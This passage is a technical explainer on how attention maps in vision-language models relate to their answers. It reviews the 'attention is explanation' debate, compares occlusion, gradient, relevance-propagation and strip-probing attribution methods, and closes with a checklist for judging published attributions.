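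Zhang and colleagues judge their cleaned maps against a box around the object the question asks about, which tests whether a map is plausible rather than faithful. For a question about a fire engine's color, cleaning could make the engine stand out more clearly even if the model answered "red" from general knowledge.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the key edit moves the brightest spot onto the target in almost half of the images, but 99% of the answers stay the same, which shows that the brightest spot is only loosely related to the answer. A cleaned map also still leaves out the value vectors and indirect routes.

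Trying several detectors and thresholds and keeping the best-looking map carries the same risk as selecting heads by how good their maps look, so researchers should choose these settings on other images too.

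## Checking an attribution by means other than attention weights

A cleaned attention map can still highlight patches that had no influence on the answer. Checking for influence requires removing part of the image and measuring how the answer changes, or at least using a score that depends on the answer. Researchers debated whether attention explains a model's output years before they studied visual sinks, and much of that debate applies to images too.

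### Is attention an explanation?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested small text models with a single attention layer. A recurrent network processed the words in order, the attention layer took a weighted sum of its hidden states, and a final layer turned the sum into a prediction. They argued that if the weights explained the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction.

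One study compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when one word is removed. It used rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both averages were around 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

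On the film reviews, replacing the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately raised the correlation between attention weights and gradients to about 0.65. This is probably because a recurrent network mixes neighbouring words into each hidden state, so attention to a position is only partly attention to the word there. Visual encoders mix image patches in a similar way.

Jain and Wallace also looked for different weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, the model attended mostly to the word "waste", but weights that favoured "was" gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the model's output for this review by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1.

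Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the weights Jain and Wallace had invented. Training had fitted the attention layer and the rest of the model to each other, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights without changing anything else. They also constructed the new weights separately for each text. With about 179 words in a review and a single number as output, many sets of weights will give the same result. The first explanation may also still be true even if a second is possible.

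Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether models performed worse without learned attention weights. On a news-sorting task, a model with fixed, equal weights scored 0.960 out of 1, and the normal model scored 0.964, so that task is unsuitable for testing whether attention explains a model's predictions. When the task was to find diabetes diagnoses in hospital records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

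They also imposed the learned weights on a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with uniform weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to make similar predictions with different attention weights. So the learned weights do identify useful words there, although on a similar task about anaemia the alternative weights worked just as well. But a word can be useful for a task without having determined a particular prediction, so this supports a weaker claim than faithfulness.

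Editing the keys of visual sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B often moved the brightest spot in the attention map but hardly changed the answers, which strengthens the case against reading the weights directly. Zhang and colleagues applied the same rule to every image inside a working model, which avoids the objection that someone invented the weights for each example. However, the result applies only to the sinks and is little evidence about the weights on other patches.

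*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention to find out which inputs mattered when other methods were designed for that purpose. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, judged that the dispute over using attention this way was unlikely to end soon. Someone who needs an attribution can set that dispute aside and ask whether the other methods work better, and whether sinks distort them too.

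### How other methods score a region

Occlusion hides one cell of the image at a time, usually under a grey square, and measures the change in the probability $p$ of the answer $a$:

$$s_c = p(a \mid x) - p(a \mid x \text{ without cell } c).$$

When each cell of an image is scored by hiding its pixels and measuring the change in the output, a sink can't get a high score merely by attracting attention. Hiding pixels differs from attention knockout, which blocks a token along with anything the token has absorbed from other patches. Both methods can miss evidence that appears in two places. Hiding pixels is also slow, because every cell needs its own run. RISE, a related method that hides random parts of the image, takes 4,000 to 8,000 runs for one map.

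Gradient methods measure how much a tiny change in the input would change the score of the answer. They need only one forward and one backward pass, but they can miss an important region if the model is so certain that a tiny change makes no difference. Sinks can affect these methods through normalisation. If a sink's hidden state is 20 times as long as usual, its gradient at that layer will be about 20 times smaller, other things being equal. Multiplying the gradient by the hidden state, as some methods do, brings the massive activation back into the attribution score.

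Relevance propagation traces the answer's score back through the layers. A method that Chefer and colleagues published in 2021 multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. For one head, with $y$ as the score of the answer and $g_i$ as the gradient of $y$ with respect to the head's output at token $i$, this gives

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_{i,j}} = g_i \cdot \bigl(\alpha_{i,j}\,W_O v_j\bigr).$$

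The length of the vector in brackets is the attention contribution. A sink with a tiny value therefore gets a low score even if it receives 60% of the attention, and a large vector counts only if it points in a direction that affects the answer. The method drops the negative products, averages over the heads and combines the layers much as attention rollout does, so it includes indirect routes. It should handle the visual sinks of Qwen3-VL well. The image sinks in Gemma 4 have values of ordinary size, so they could still dominate the result.

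Token activation maps don't use attention weights. They pass the hidden state of each image token through the model's output layer and record how strongly it activates a word in the answer. A high score for "dog" shows that a token encodes a dog, but the model may not have used that token. For example, in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, audio tokens encoded sounds that the captions left out. A sink that holds a summary of the scene could also score highly for an object elsewhere in the picture.

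### Asking the model about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* (2026) presents a method that needs no access to the inside of the model. It cuts the image into $K$ rows and $K$ columns and shows the model each strip alone, asking whether the thing in the query is present. It then compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply and multiplies the results for rows and columns:

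$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}} .$$

Suppose the third row gets a probability of 0.9, the fifth column gets 0.8, and all the other strips get 0.1. The cell where that row and column cross scores 0.72, the product of the two probabilities. The other cells in that row score 0.09, the other cells in that column score 0.08, and the rest score 0.01. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs (one for each strip), while occlusion takes 65 (one for each cell and one for the whole image).

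Sinks may form while the model processes a strip, but the attention they receive doesn't appear in the map, which consists only of probabilities. The method also works on closed models if the provider returns the probabilities of the first word, and *AnswerMap* includes examples from GPT-6-sol. The method's main weakness is that it treats rows and columns separately. If two matching objects are in different rows and different columns, the map highlights four cells, two of which are empty.

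*AnswerMap* tests the maps in two ways. The agreement test uses RefCOCOg, a set of descriptions of objects in photographs. The model points to the object named in the query, and the AUC is the probability that the map ranks the cell at that point above a random cell. In the deletion test, the experimenters grey out the eight highest-scoring cells out of 64 and count how many correct answers change. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

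| Method | Agreement (AUC) | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 × 8 | 82.4% | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 64.9% | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Relevance propagation | 65.6% | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token activation | 69.3% | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, selected layer | 38.0% | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 46.4% | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 45.7% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
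| Random | 48.6% | 8.2% | 4.5% |

AnswerMap leads in every column, but its lead over occlusion in the deletion test is small. That lead is less than one percentage point in the three other models tested (InternVL3.5-8B and two larger versions of Qwen3-VL). For someone who only wants to find the region an answer depends on, AnswerMap's main advantage over occlusion is speed (0.41 seconds per map against 1.80).

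Relevance propagation does much better than raw attention, although it starts from the same weights. Its AUC falls from 65.6% to 42.0% when it uses only the last layer. *AnswerMap* doesn't test why. Most information from the image may have already reached the text before the last layer, as it had in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, so using that layer alone would miss the paths the information took.

### Why raw attention did so badly

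*AnswerMap* attributes raw attention's poor agreement to sinks. Sinks can explain why the average position of the attention barely moves from one query to the next, since a few tokens with very high attention dominate the average. But they can't explain an AUC of 38%, because in an image of 200 tokens, five sinks that outrank the right token lower the AUC by at most 2.5 percentage points. Many ordinary tokens must also have received more attention than the right one, perhaps because of a broader bias toward certain positions.

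The selected layer also has a lower AUC than the last layer, so it was evidently selected using another measure of agreement. Zhang and colleagues, using different images, found that at the best layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, the brightest token lay on the target in 82% of cases. The 38% therefore isn't a limit on how well attention can locate an object.

*AnswerMap* does not mention removing sinks from its attention maps, so the comparison applies only to raw maps. Removing sinks could matter in the deletion test, where a few of them might take up half of the eight places and leave less room for the relevant region. Even with raw maps, deleting the most-attended region on TextVQA changed more than twice as many answers as deleting a random one. On GQA, raw attention did no better than chance.

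### What AnswerMap's own tests leave open

The agreement test compares two ways of asking a model where something is, but neither shows why the model gave a particular answer. AnswerMap would probably highlight a fire engine even if the model had guessed its colour, since the model can recognise the engine in a strip.

AnswerMap shows where the model finds the thing in the query, but there is some evidence that it doesn't show whether the answer depended on it. The experimenters greyed out the whole image to find out which TextVQA answers depended on the image. AnswerMap's highest cell score predicted this dependence no better than chance (an AUC of 49%). Deleting the highlighted region was a better test, since it changed 57.4% of the answers that needed the image and 22.0% of those that didn't.

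*AnswerMap* also reports results for a random close-up, a control missing from Zhang and colleagues' tests of cropping. Adding a close-up of the highlighted region raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B on 500 TextVQA questions from 91.6% to 92.4%, a gain of four questions, while adding a random close-up lowered it to 89.0%. The random close-up still corrected 38% of the answers that had been wrong, compared with 50% for the close-up of the highlighted region. Many corrections evidently come from adding any second image, so a corrected answer is weak evidence that the crop was in the right place.

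### Deleting the highlighted region

The deletion test can check any map, however it was made. Like attention knockout, it needs a random control. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) gives a clear example, using a system built on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking that splits a question into smaller claims to check. For each claim, a separate module, the visual grounder, attends to the image and inserts 32 vectors into the model's reasoning.

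They masked the regions that received the most attention from the grounder and compared accuracy on V\* with accuracy after masking the same number of random regions.

| Regions masked | Accuracy on V\* |
|---|---|
| None | 83.8% |
| Random | 77.7% |
| Most attended | 36.5% |

Masking the attended regions lowered the score by 47.3 points, while masking random regions lowered it by 6.1, so about 41 points of the drop come from the choice of regions. This is strong evidence that the system's answers depend on the regions the grounder attends to.

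The result doesn't carry over to the attention maps of an ordinary language model. The attention here belongs to the separate grounder, and training rewarded it for resembling a SigLIP map whenever the answer was correct. The language model's own attention received no such reward. Repeating the deletion test on a grounder trained without the reward would show how much the reward contributes to the result.

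The random control is also easy to beat, because targets in V\* are tiny and so random regions mostly cover background. Masking a different object of the same size would be a harder control.

Even with a good control, a deletion test checks only whether a map highlights the right place. Boxes drawn by hand around the targets would also pass, even if the person drawing them knew nothing about the model. Showing that the model took information from particular tokens also requires attention knockout. The deletion test can still reveal a bad map before anyone has identified its sinks, because a map full of sinks should usually fail it.

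Covering a region with a grey square makes the image unnatural, which could itself confuse a model. In *AnswerMap*, blurring the region changed 54.0% of the TextVQA answers, almost the same share as greying it out did, so the colour of the mask wasn't responsible for the changes.

### Does a sharp map mean a correct answer?

People often trust an answer more when the attention map has one compact bright area. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They measured the number of separate bright areas in a map and its entropy,

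$$H = -\sum_{s} m_s \ln m_s ,$$

where $m_s$ is patch $s$'s share of the attention to the image. Concentrated attention has low entropy. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of bright areas and −0.012 for entropy. In both cases, the 95% confidence interval excludes any correlation stronger than 0.05.

Sinks are one reason to expect a weak relation. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, and attention spread evenly over them has an entropy of 6.4 nats. If one token receives half of the attention and the rest is spread evenly over the others, the entropy falls to 3.9 nats, whether that token shows the object in question or empty sky.

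In some models, the shape of attention carries some information about whether an answer is correct. For PaliGemma, the best combination of attention features explained 8% of the variation in correctness, a correlation of about 0.28. A neural network trained on the attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 72.5%, but it used patterns that nobody could see by looking at a heat map. A classifier trained on the hidden state of a single layer reached 95.6% on the same benchmark.

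When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and by 11.3 in PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting visual features. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they report no random control, and masking a random 30% of patches could easily lower accuracy by several points too. They also give no figure for Qwen2-VL.

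A better control might shrink the effect, but the two results wouldn't conflict either way. The correlation measures whether questions with sharper maps are answered correctly more often than other questions. Masking compares results on the same question with and without certain patches. The model may need those patches whether they form one bright area or many.

The correlation can also be near zero because sharp attention helps with some questions and not with others. In about 15% of the LLaVA-1.5 failures that Mann and colleagues examined, attention was concentrated on the right object. In one case the model attended only to a chair and then answered that there was no chair. Many correct answers with scattered attention were to questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

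Suppose a model answers 80% of object questions and 60% of scene questions correctly when its attention maps are sharp, and 60% and 80% when they are scattered. If each type of map occurs equally often with object and scene questions, accuracy is 70% for both types, so the correlation between sharpness and accuracy is zero. Masking the most-attended patches could still lower accuracy in all four groups.

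The location of attention can be useful even though its sharpness is a poor guide to correctness. Answers improved when Liu and colleagues highlighted the evidence deep layers attended to.

A second paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), almost certainly describes the same study as the first, so it should not count as independent confirmation. The two papers share a first author, code repository, models and set of 3,090 questions, and they report the same correlations and masking losses. A few secondary figures differ. For example, after the researchers bypassed one feed-forward network in Qwen2-VL, accuracy was 60% in one paper and 65% in the other, although both report a rise of five points from 55%.

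### A checklist for published attributions

Claims based on total attention need the same checks as heat maps. Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, asked models to describe small differences between two pictures. They observed heavy attention to the system prompt in the early layers of Qwen2.5-VL and concluded that this attention suppresses visual information. But much of it may go to the text sink. The conclusion would be more convincing if they reported the sink's share separately and tested whether blocking attention to the rest of the system prompt improves the answers.

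A reader can put the following questions to any published attribution:

- Which layers, heads and text tokens does the map come from? The authors should have chosen them on images other than the ones they present as evidence.
- How much of the attention goes to sinks, including the text sink, and how did the authors identify them? A cleaned map should appear next to the raw one, along with the share of answers that stayed the same if the cleaning changed the model.
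- Does the map change when the question changes and the image stays the same? If it doesn't, the bright areas may be sinks or a fixed preference for certain positions.
- Does hiding the highlighted region change the answer more often than hiding other regions of the same size? This matters most, because a map can pass every other check and still show something the answer didn't depend on.
- Does the result hold in more than one model, preferably from different families? Two sizes of Qwen3-VL are weaker support than one Qwen3-VL and one Gemma 4, whose sinks behave differently.
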